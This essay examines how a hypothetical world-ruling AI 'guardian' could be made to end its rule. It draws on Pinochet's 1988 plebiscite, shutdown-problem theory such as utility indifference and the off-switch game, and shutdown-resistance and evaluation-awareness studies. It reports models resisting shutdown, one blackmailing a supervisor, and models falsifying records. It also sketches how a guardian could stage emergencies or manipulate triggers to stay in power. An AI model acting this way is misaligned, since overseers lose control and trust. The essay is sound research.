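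A Last Judge also could not stop a guardian that went wrong after launch, because the judge's veto applies only before then. Yudkowsky expected that the AI would at some point start irrevocably and its makers would have no further special role, and he was not sure the design would need a judge at all. After launch, the system's role could end only if the system calculated that people wanted it to end.

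### Who could check the verdict?

A system that computes whether people would want it to end is judging its own case. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people would want it to end, and an independent 20% chance that it has a fault that makes it always conclude they would want it to stay. Without the fault, it is always right. If it announces that people would want it to stay, there is still a 17% chance that they would want it to end. An announcement that people would want it to end is much better evidence, since this fault could never produce it.

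Yudkowsky wrote that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following that person's volition. He thought an AI called for different precautions, because humans are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too inclined to interfere in their lives for their own good. But people would need some way to confirm that an AI was better in both respects. He also suspected that showing people an AI's reasoning would harm them, because they should work out their own philosophies. Keeping that reasoning private would make the AI's verdict even harder to check.

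People could test the shorter extrapolations. A thousand randomly chosen people might spend a year studying whether to keep the guardian, while a separate AI made a sealed prediction of how they would vote at the end. If the AI were accurate in many such trials, people would have some reason to trust its predictions of how a year of study would change their opinions. They could not run the same test on what humanity would think after centuries of moral growth, which is where CEV is supposed to go furthest beyond an ordinary vote.

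An actual vote is a worse guide than an extrapolation to what people would think if they knew all the facts. Voters may be badly informed, and a persuasive guardian could mislead them. But thousands of observers can watch the ballot boxes and add up the results for themselves. In deciding whether a ruler should go, being able to check the result seems more important than the extra wisdom an extrapolation might provide, at least until someone finds a way to check the extrapolation too.

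A mandate could still use both a vote and the guardian's own calculation. The guardian would have to leave if people voted for it to leave, or if it calculated that they would want it gone, but it could never use the calculation to overrule a vote. It would then rely on its calculation only when the result was that it should leave, which is the more believable result. But giving the mandate two ways to end would make a premature ending more likely.

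### Goertzel's bar on unpopular actions

The AI Nanny would be inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew the results in advance. This requires much less extrapolation than Yudkowsky's approach, which Goertzel considered extremely speculative and thought would probably take astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. The Nanny only has to predict how people would react if they knew an action's results, and it could often find out by telling a random sample of them and asking.

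The bar on actions that a strong majority would oppose gives people some protection during the Nanny's rule, but it is a poor way to end that rule. A 55% majority would probably not count as strong. Even if 90% of people wanted the Nanny gone, the bar covers only its actions, and it is unclear whether remaining in power is an action. Handing over control clearly is an action, so if a strong majority wanted the Nanny to stay by year 200, the bar would conflict with its instruction to cede control. Goertzel's sketch does not specify which should take priority. For the bar to let a strong majority end the Nanny's rule, drafters would have to add that staying in power counts as an action and that the instruction to cede control takes priority over the bar.

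### How Pinochet came to face a vote

In 1988, ten years after the ballot with the flag and the black rectangle, Pinochet lost a vote that his own constitution required. He had taken power in a coup in September 1973 with the heads of Chile's navy, air force and national police, the Carabineros. The junta they formed suspended the existing constitution the next day. For several years Pinochet insisted that his government had goals but no deadlines.

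Pinochet became subject to a deadline because he wanted to be president. Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, explains that Pinochet used the title of president to raise himself above the other commanders and to present himself as the rightful successor to Chile's earlier presidents. But Chilean presidents served fixed terms under a constitution, so he needed a fixed term and a constitution to complete his claim.

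Officially, about two thirds of voters approved the new constitution in September 1980, in a referendum that some observers called fraudulent. It took effect in March 1981 and gave Pinochet eight years in office. Before his term ended, the commanders had to agree unanimously on a candidate for the next eight years. If they could not agree within 48 hours, the National Security Council, which the junta's members dominated, would choose one by majority vote. Chileans would then accept or reject that candidate in a plebiscite.

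If voters accepted the candidate, he would become president, and congressional elections would follow nine months later. If they refused, Pinochet and the junta would stay for one more year, and the country would hold open elections for president and Congress. So the regime had to win a majority to continue, and everyone knew in advance what would follow if it lost. Valenzuela has no doubt that Pinochet expected to serve both terms.

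Pinochet's opponents had denounced the constitution as illegitimate, and taking part in the plebiscite meant accepting its rules. They eventually decided that taking part was their best way to get rid of him. In February 1988, fourteen parties formed a coalition to campaign for "No". The other commanders would have preferred a civilian candidate, but Pinochet got himself nominated at the end of August.

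### The campaign and the count

The opposition had spent several years persuading people to register, although many feared repression or expected fraud. About 7.4 million Chileans had registered by the time of the vote. Valenzuela thinks the electoral rules were one important reason for the result, because officials used the ones written for the permanent constitution instead of the arrangements that governed the rest of Pinochet's rule.

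From 5 September, each side had 15 minutes of free television a night. The No campaign combined testimony from torture victims with a rainbow, a catchy song and the promise that joy was coming. The Yes campaign warned of a return to the chaos before the coup. The government still had advantages, including much friendlier news coverage, and police often stopped opposition rallies.

Foreigners helped too. According to the National Security Archive's *Oscars* (2013), the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation, provided about $1.6 million for registration, polling, media advice and a parallel count of the votes. Hundreds of international observers also came. A vote on a guardian of the whole world could have a parallel count as well, but every country that might pay for it would be within the guardian's reach.

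On 5 October 1988, 97.6% of registered voters took part in Chile's plebiscite. "No" won 56.0% of the valid votes, 54.7% of all votes including blank and spoiled ones, and 53.4% of all registered voters. If the constitution had required a two-thirds vote to remove Pinochet, he would have stayed in office for another eight years.

### Why the junta accepted the result

Pinochet did not intend to accept defeat. Shortly before the vote, US intelligence learned that his supporters planned to stage violence, declare a state of emergency and postpone the plebiscite indefinitely. The constitution set out what would follow a Yes or a No, but those provisions did not cover a vote that the government annulled.

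That evening the government announced that "Yes" was ahead and then stopped publishing hourly results. A CIA informant later described a plan to send celebrating "Yes" voters into the streets, provoke clashes with the opposition and call in the army. The plan failed when the Carabineros refused to lift their cordon in the capital. The National Security Archive adds that regime officials had revealed it to American agents and election monitors.

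The junta met Pinochet at about one in the morning. On his way in, General Fernando Matthei, the head of the air force, told reporters that "No" seemed to have won. According to *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, a US Defense Intelligence Agency report, he did this to limit Pinochet's options. Pinochet brought a document that would give him extraordinary powers and spoke of using the armed forces to seize the capital. Matthei refused to sign, as did the head of the Carabineros and General Gordon, who held the army's seat on the junta.

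The agency warned that it had not finally evaluated this information, and some of it seems to originate with Matthei, whom it shows in a good light. But the informant's account of the police agrees with the main point that Pinochet needed other people's help to stay in power and did not get it.

The commanders had a legal basis for refusing. Under the constitution's temporary provisions, the president needed the junta's unanimous consent to declare a state of siege, so any one member could block it. They also had less to lose than he did, because they had not wanted him as the candidate and could treat the result as his personal defeat. The parallel count and Matthei's remark to the press made a false result hard to sustain. The United States had warned Chilean officials, including Pinochet, that cancelling the vote would seriously damage relations.

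It is hard to say which of these reasons mattered most. Nearly all of them depended on people who had forces, information or money that Pinochet did not control. A guardian stronger than everyone else might face nobody with such independent resources.

### The powers that outlived the vote

The military could also accept the result because it would keep much of its power. Pinochet remained president for 17 months after losing the vote, until Patricio Aylwin, who had won an open election, replaced him on 11 March 1990. In between, Pinochet and the opposition negotiated changes to the constitution. *Reforma de la Constitución Política de la República de Chile de 1980* records what his opponents had asked for, including a fully elected Congress, more civilians on the National Security Council and an end to the rule that protected military commanders from dismissal.

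They got only part of this. In July 1989, 91% of voters approved a package of 54 amendments, which gave civilians more weight on the council. But the Senate kept its appointed members, and the president still could not freely dismiss the commanders. Pinochet stayed on as head of the army until March 1998 and then became a senator for life. Chile abolished the appointed senators and gave its president the power to dismiss commanders only in 2005.

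The constitution has lasted even longer. Valenzuela calls this continuity partly an illusion because Chileans have changed the text so much, but they rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023. The 1988 plebiscite had asked them only whether Pinochet should have another term as president. A ballot on a guardian would have to cover its surveillance systems, its robots and its control over laboratories, or voters might take away its title and find that it could still shut down a laboratory.

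## Whether a guardian would carry out its own end

Even if people vote to end the mandate, observers check the count, and the certifier announces the result, someone still has to carry out the decision. Unlike Pinochet, a guardian with its own robots, factories and surveillance systems would not need anyone's help to stay in power, and nobody would be strong enough to remove it.

The enforcement problem is that a court could order the guardian to leave but couldn't make it go. An exit guarantee can therefore hold only if the guardian's own goals lead it to end its rule, or if its power depends on something outside it that it cannot disable or replace.

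### Keys that expire

In 2026 the independent researcher Lucas Assis proposed an outside lock called the Cincinnatus Token, modeled on the Roman dictatorship, which gave one man absolute power for a limited time in an emergency. Cincinnatus was a dictator who, according to tradition, went back to his farm as soon as he had won. In a crisis, two bodies could each vote by a two-thirds majority to appoint a "Warden", drawn at random from a sealed list of 7 to 20 candidates that could include AI systems. The Warden would receive a cryptographic key, which is secret data that computers check before they accept a command. The key would work for exactly 72 hours and could not renew itself. It would then destroy itself on every computer in the network that validates it.

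Assis argues that the Warden's character would no longer matter, because the constraints are "cryptographic, not moral". This is plausible if the Warden is weaker than the network. But a key only controls machines that check for it. A guardian with robot factories could build robots that obey it without a key, or replace the software on the computers that check keys, so it would not need to forge one. A Warden might not manage this in 72 hours, but a guardian with a 20-year mandate would have plenty of time.

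The Roman example has the same weakness. Assis says the dictatorship worked for centuries, then failed under Sulla and Caesar after the civic culture around it had decayed. So the time limit seems to have depended on other Romans being willing and able to uphold it.

An expiring key wouldn't stop the guardian from giving commands after its mandate ended, but it would make the end obvious, because every later command would lack a valid key.

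A more violent lock has the same problem. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of betrayal. Before betraying anyone, the AI would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but Armstrong thought this would be only slightly harder for a very intelligent machine. He proposed changing the AI's goals so that it would not care whether the explosives went off.

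### Paying the guardian to leave

A guardian does not need a fear of death to resist its own end. Whatever its job is, it can usually do more of it while it is running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. (To say that an AI "wants" something here only means that it acts as if it did.)

Suppose the guardian's goals make its continued rule worth 100 and its ending worth 20, and the trigger for its ending has a 50% chance of occurring. If the guardian leaves the trigger alone, the expected value is 60. Blocking the trigger guarantees 100, so blocking is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than 40 in value.

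The designers could remove this motive by adding a payment for ending. The payment isn't money, just extra value that the guardian's goals assign to the outcome in which its rule ends. With a payment of 80, ending is worth 100 too:

| Payment | Value of ending | What the guardian would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Spend up to 40 to block the trigger |
| 70 | 90 | Spend up to 5 to block it |
| 80 | 100 | Spend nothing either way |
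| 90 | 110 | Spend up to 5 to bring it about |

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved a general version of this for an AI with a shutdown button. If the reward for being shut down is too low, the AI will accept some loss to keep people from pressing the button. If the reward is too high, the AI will accept some loss to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something harmful to alarm them. A guardian given too large a reward for being dismissed might frighten voters into dismissing it.

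A small error in the payment does no harm if interfering with the trigger is hard enough. With a payment of 79, the guardian gains only half a unit by blocking, which may not be worth the effort. But a more capable guardian can deceive a certifier more easily, so the payment has to be more exact.

The correct payment also changes over time. If a dangerous new disease makes the guardian's rule worth 150 in year 30, a payment of 80 leaves it with a strong reason to stay. Armstrong's method, which Soares and colleagues adapted, therefore recalculates the payment as circumstances change:

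payment = expected value of continuing − expected value of ending

This is called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI with such goals shuts down when it observes that someone has pressed the button, and that it will not give up even a little of what it values to change the chance of a press. Until it observes a press, it behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody would ever press the button.

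### What an indifferent guardian neglects

An AI that behaves as if nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the guardian is designing robots to enforce its rules in laboratories. Robots that stop when the mandate ends take a little longer to build, so its rule is worth 99 with them and 100 with robots that never stop. If the mandate ended and the robots carried on regardless, the guardian's goals would rate this as a disaster, worth −1,000. We might expect it to give up one unit to avoid that risk. But the payment grows to cover the disaster:

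| Type of robot | Value of continuing | Value of ending | Payment | Ending plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when the mandate ends | 99 | 20 | 79 | 99 |
| Never stops | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The guardian does better with robots that never stop, whether or not its mandate ends, so it builds those.

Over several decades, a guardian would make thousands of decisions like this, including some about the design of its own successors. In each one, the slightest convenience would outweigh the exit clause. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that an AI might gain by dismantling its shutdown button, since it could reuse the parts.

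A guardian could therefore obey the order to end and still leave much of its power in place. *Human Control* (2023) addresses this by counting an AI as shut down only if its subagents, meaning other AIs that work for it, have also shut down. It treats the AI's decision to obey as a separate matter.

Indifference also gives the guardian a motive for what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the next decade is equally likely to go well, making the guardian's rule worth 100, or badly, making it worth 40, for an average of 70. If the guardian secretly arranges for the trigger to occur if the decade goes badly, its rule continues only in good decades. The expected value of continuing is then 100, and the compensation for leaving rises to match, so the guardian can expect 100 either way. It would leave during the bad decades, when people might need it most.

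Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that builds a tiny arm to press its own shutdown button if a coin lands tails. The same reasoning can make an AI resist shutdown. If it expects people to shut it down after something it considers very good news, it has a reason to change those people.

Armstrong recommended tying the shutdown to an event that nobody can influence, ideally a quantum measurement. This would suit a mandate that ends by lottery, but not one that ends with a safety certificate or a vote, because the guardian can affect both. He also warned that an AI that improves itself might undermine its own indifference. He expected the AI to stay indifferent through each rewrite if this didn't put it at a disadvantage, but he did not think this was guaranteed.

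According to Soares and colleagues, a later version of Armstrong's method makes the AI maintain its shutdown machinery, but also makes it act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. They concluded in 2015 that nobody had a satisfactory solution. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes what a solution would look like. The AI would want to preserve its shutdown switch, even when it could modify itself, but would not want to prevent people from pressing the switch or cause them to press it.

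### Deferring to people's judgement

A payment compensates the guardian for losing something it considers good. Another approach makes the guardian unsure whether its rule is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off.

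Suppose a guardian is deciding whether to stay in power for another decade. It thinks there is a 60% chance that staying would be good for people, worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would be bad, worth −10. Staying without asking is worth +2 on average, and leaving is worth 0. If it asks, and people always judge correctly, it stays only when that is good for them, which is worth +6 on average. Asking is the best option because the guardian learns from their answer whether staying would be good.

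Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in their model, a robot never gains by disabling its off switch if the human is perfectly rational. As long as the robot thinks its plan could be good or bad, it does strictly better by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

This advantage shrinks as the guardian becomes more certain. If it is 99% sure that its rule is good, staying without asking is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. A few human mistakes can then reverse the result. If people give the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.4, so the guardian does better by ignoring them. At that error rate, it will stop deferring once it is more than 95% sure, because it then trusts its own judgement more than theirs.

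A machine is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But after watching humanity for 50 years, a guardian might think of us much as we think of that toddler. It would know a great deal about what people want, and it would have seen them make many bad decisions.

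A guardian would also know things that voters did not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown even if it has the same goals as the human and the human is perfectly rational. For example, a guardian that had just discovered a plot to release a virus might avoid shutdown because it was sure that voters would keep it if they knew, but could not tell them without alerting the plotters. Some obvious remedies can make this problem worse.

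According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when people are not fully rational, an AI will leave its off-switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what they want. The paper therefore recommends against building AI systems that cannot represent this uncertainty. Designers might try to keep a guardian uncertain throughout its rule, but they would have to prevent it from learning much about the people it is supposed to protect.

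It also matters what the guardian is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It does not know whether opiates or stimulants would work better and would willingly learn the answer from us, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

In the off-switch game, the robot lets a human switch it off because the human's choice is evidence about whether its plan is good. It has no such reason to allow a shutdown caused by lightning, which is not evidence about the plan. A fixed end date is more like the lightning, because the arrival of 1 January 2100 gives the guardian no new evidence about whether people still need it. So even a very uncertain guardian might respect a vote or a panel's certificate but see little reason to respect a date.

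### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asked more generally which kinds of AI would interfere with a shutdown button. In his model, an AI can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. His first theorem is that, under six conditions, an AI that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an AI with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. Most of the conditions require the AI to have consistent preferences and think at least one step ahead. Another requires it not to care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

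The first theorem would be harmless if the AI had no preference about the button, but the second suggests that a useful AI will often have one. Thornley's example is an AI that discovers facts. It can have a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, it should prefer discovering more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. Thornley also assumes its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal.

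Suppose an agent prefers more facts to fewer. If it considers a short life with three facts equal to a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four to that short life. Each short life can therefore be equal in value to at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prefer one length of life to the other. The same would be true of a guardian that could rule for 20 or 40 years and prevent between zero and five pandemics.

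The third theorem is that a more patient AI, meaning one that cares more about the future, will sacrifice more now to influence the button later. Suppose a guardian counts each year's results half as much as those of the year before. It will do almost nothing today to avoid a dismissal ten years away. But it will also do almost nothing about a pandemic equally far off, because 100 units of damage then count as only 0.1 units now. A guardian that cares equally about every year would work hard to prevent that pandemic, but it might work just as hard, for decades, to stay in power.

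Thornley treats the conditions as a list of places to look for a solution, not as proof that the problem is impossible, since an AI that leaves its button alone must violate at least one of them. He is exploring whether to give up completeness. An AI might have no ranking between a short and a long life, just as someone might be unable to rank two careers even after one offered a slightly higher salary. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with uncertainty about what people want.

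Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a follow-up in which Cullen and colleagues trained simple AI systems to collect coins on small grids without preferring longer or shorter games. The systems collected nearly as many coins as possible in games of any given length, and chose between the lengths almost at random. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can forfeit large rewards. If a longer game offers a thousand more coins, the AI should obviously keep playing, but it would still stop early about half the time.

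A guardian like this would not fight to extend its rule, but it also should not choose at random between ruling for 20 years and ruling for 200. Its designers would still have to ensure that the trigger determines when its rule ends. They would also have to define what counts as an end, because a guardian that passes its powers to a successor it built might treat this as the end of a short rule or the continuation of a long one.

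Thorstad also thinks that Thornley's first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an AI to stop. His dog prefers to eat something disgusting that it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people's wishes might prefer to keep running but still prefer to obey a request to stop. An urgent request would also be evidence that carrying on could lead to catastrophe. Thornley doubts that anyone could train an AI to be averse to interfering with the shutdown button and be confident that the aversion was strong and general enough.

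Thorstad's point about warnings is persuasive when an AI is about to cause a disaster by mistake. It is much less reassuring when the AI is a guardian, which exists to prevent disasters and may expect one if it leaves. The guardian might interpret an urgent request to stop as a sign that someone had deceived the voters.

### A guardian that wants to end

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI a single final goal, its own shutdown. People would get useful work from it by keeping shutdown out of its reach until it finished its tasks, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe. If the AI learned to break into the safe, it would use this dangerous new skill to switch itself off instead of harming anyone.

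Shutdown is an easier goal to define than something like human flourishing. An AI that has shut down also cannot keep checking that it has succeeded, whereas an AI told to make a thousand paperclips might count them forever because it can never be certain of the count. Goldstein and Robinson also think that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to remove its goal. This would be useful in an exit guarantee, because the guardian would protect its own exit clause.

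Such a guardian would probably shut down far too early and would be very unlikely to stay too long. The obstacles to its shutdown would have to be stronger than the guardian, but nothing is stronger than it. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a highly capable AI may shut down immediately. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an AI that seeks its own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful, for the same reason. In a laboratory, researchers could improve the obstacles and try again, but if a guardian shut down on its first day, the world might not have time for a second attempt.

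The guardian might also misbehave to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures instead, so that its users turn it off. They suggest shutting such an AI down slowly, by gradually reducing its computing power, so that misbehaving would be a less effective way to reach its goal than doing the work. They allow that no arrangement of this kind might work for a superintelligence. If the certifier's declaration were the only way out, a shutdown-seeking guardian would have a strong incentive to obtain it by fraud or threats.

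Successors are a problem here too. A guardian that could shut down only after preventing pandemics for 20 years might build other AIs to help, and those might not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an AI that builds another AI faces the same dangers we do, so it has a reason to give the new one a safe goal, such as shutdown. That is a good reply while the first AI is still running, but a guardian that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what its helpers do afterwards. The danger could be even worse if the guardian regarded every copy of itself as part of itself, because, as Goldstein and Robinson note, it might then try to destroy the world to make sure no copy survived.

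### Tests on present AI models

Nobody can test a guardian, but researchers have tested whether current AI models stop when people tell them to. Thorstad describes a 2025 example in which the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

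Thorstad also examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models in the study, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

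These rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if this left the task unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% when the researchers said that this instruction took priority over every other.

It is unclear how much of this was resistance and how much was confusion. The models had a task to finish, and at first nobody had told them that shutting down mattered more. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind found that three leading models completely stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. They also stopped completely when the team gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad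 adds that the study used a single task with no harm at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Still, three of the models had disabled or avoided a shutdown they knew was coming, and they needed clear instructions to stop.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove some of this ambiguity. The researchers took recordings of AI systems doing computer work, inserted a request to stop, and asked each model to respond as if it were in the middle of the job. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the person in charge. They tested seven models over 63,000 trials.

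The models usually stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials based on fixing software, 3.6% of trials based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of trials based on recorded sessions with real software developers. In earlier runs without the signature check, the rates were mostly much higher. The researchers also hid false requests to stop in files that the models read during their work, where the correct response was to ignore them. These are the results for the command-line tasks:

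| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a false request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

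When the models had no way to check who was asking, those that best obeyed real requests to stop also tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. A guardian could face the same trade-off between failing to end when it should and ending too early.

In the sessions with real developers, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request and confirmed that it was genuine. Many models gave ordinary reasons for continuing. In about a quarter of all failures in those sessions, the model put the task first. Kimi, for example, confirmed one request but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish why it continued. On all three kinds of task, the models complied most often when the request said that the people who had ordered the work had cancelled it. So a model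 may stop more readily when its work is no longer wanted than when someone merely interrupts it.

### From a coding task to a world government

These tests are poor evidence about a guardian, which would be giving up control of the world rather than a maths problem or a half-finished piece of software. If a model puts its task first when the task is to fix a bug, we might worry about one whose task is to save lives. But a guardian's makers could spend years designing it around an exit clause, which nobody had done for these models.

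A low failure rate is also less reassuring when a guardian is made of many parts. Suppose it runs as 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of refusing to stop. If their decisions are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one refuses. The copies that might have restrained it will have shut down.

Thorstad's criticism of another theorem bears on whether good behaviour in training would carry over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have earned it a perfect score in training. In a new situation with many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of those goals favour carrying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because present models apply what they have learned to similar cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake, for example, probably would not steal an albino snake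 either. Those two cases are clearly alike, but it is harder to say what training case would be similar enough to giving up a world government after 50 years.

The guardian's makers could hold shutdown drills, but Goldstein and Robinson point out that a dangerous AI that knows it is in a test may imitate a safe one until it no longer has to. A guardian that planned to stay would therefore pass every drill, as would one that planned to leave, so people would learn little from the results about which they had. Even a drill that really suspended the guardian would differ from a permanent end. Goldstein and Robinson note that an AI that expects to be restarted may have a reason to set up defences before it is suspended.

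## How triggers could be forged or blocked

If the designers succeed, the guardian will end its rule as soon as the certifier declares that the trigger has occurred. Someone could then remove the guardian without a fight by faking the trigger, or keep it in power just by blocking the trigger or hiding it from the certifier.

### Who gains

A government that the guardian keeps from building a biological weapon would gain from forging the trigger for the guardian's end. If it needs six months to finish the weapon, it would care little if people discovered the fraud a year later.

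Those who benefit from the guardian's rule want it to continue. They might include small countries it protects from their neighbours, companies that supply parts for its robots, and officials who owe their jobs to it.

Certifiers can have interests of their own. Panel members who will lose their salaries when the mandate ends have a reason to ask for another year of tests. They also risk more blame for ending the mandate wrongly than for extending it wrongly. If they declare the world safe and a pandemic follows, everyone will know who signed the certificate, but if they keep the guardian unnecessarily, probably nobody can prove it. A certifier that is tired of the job may instead favor ending the mandate, as Britain did when it vouched for Iraq.

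The panel's voting rule affects how many members someone must bribe to control the decision. If all nine members must agree that the danger has passed, someone who wants the guardian to stay has to bribe only one of them, while someone who wants it gone may have to bribe all nine. Under majority rule, either side needs five votes.

The guardian could gain from either kind of fraud, depending on whether its goals make its ending worth too little or too much. Each trigger invites a different manipulation:

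| Trigger | To end the mandate too early | To keep the guardian too long |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Disrupt the renewal vote so that the mandate lapses | Stage an emergency that seems to justify renewal |
| Safety condition | Fake evidence that the danger has passed | Withhold that evidence, or create a new danger |
| Popular decision | Mislead voters into dismissing the guardian | Mislead voters into keeping it |

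### Staging an emergency

Nobody can forge a date, so manipulators would target the decision to renew. Pinochet's supporters could not stage a crisis without the police, but a guardian would need much less help. It could stop inspecting one careless laboratory, wait for an accident, and then, a month before the vote, contain the outbreak at a few hundred cases. Investigators would find nothing faked, because the virus, the accident and the rescue would all be real.

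A guardian might be able to manipulate a trigger without causing any new threat. If it foils 40 plots a year, it could keep quiet about most of them, then truthfully announce them all in the last month of its term.

An emergency just before a renewal vote is some evidence that the guardian staged it. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that their guardian is the kind that would stage one then, and a 10% chance that a genuine one would happen in that period anyway. If an emergency occurs, the chance that their guardian is the dishonest kind rises to 71%. They might still hesitate to dismiss the guardian, because a staged outbreak can kill as many people as a genuine one.

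The mandate could limit what an emergency can change. For example, an emergency could postpone the guardian's end once, by 90 days, but never cancel it. Some such limit seems necessary, since presidents have stayed in office by delaying elections. But a real crisis might last longer than 90 days, and people would then lose the guardian during it.

### Faking evidence of safety

A panel that certifies safety relies on records and tests. The guardian would keep many of the records, and current AI models sometimes falsify theirs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits in which AI agents with a lot of computing power searched for ways to make other models misbehave. The auditors found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress, and models that fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Because the audits looked for bad behaviour, they don't show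 how common it is in ordinary use. They do suggest that an AI can falsify records without plotting to keep power, since these models were trying to finish ordinary tasks.

Tests look harder to fake because the panel can watch the result itself, but whoever is being tested may behave differently once they realise it. This matters most if the panel has to test an AI, such as the successor to Goertzel's Nanny.

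Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews early signs of it. In 2025 the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that a later model, Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested 20% of the time early in its training and 80% of the time by the end.

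Li and colleagues measured this ability directly by collecting 413 records of AI models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, then asking 12 models which were which. Their score is the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real work, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to company safety documentation that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

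Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their scores show what a model can recognise when asked. A model might never consider the question unprompted. Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it has such awareness either. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model did not always put this awareness into words.

The evidence is more mixed on whether models act on what they recognise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A safety panel should fear the pattern in Fable 5.2, though it comes from a few days' work that peralice calls very tentative. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*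 instead reports that eight open-weight models changed their answers to questions about safety, politics and moral dilemmas little or not at all when their reasoning mentioned a test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar programming work for real users. The models did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases and only 5% to 23% of the real ones. One possible reason is that they misjudged the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning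 for a trick.

So a panel could not allow for evaluation awareness just by subtracting a few points from every score. It would have to know what each AI thought the panel wanted. The test was still useful for comparing models, since OpenAI notes that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use.

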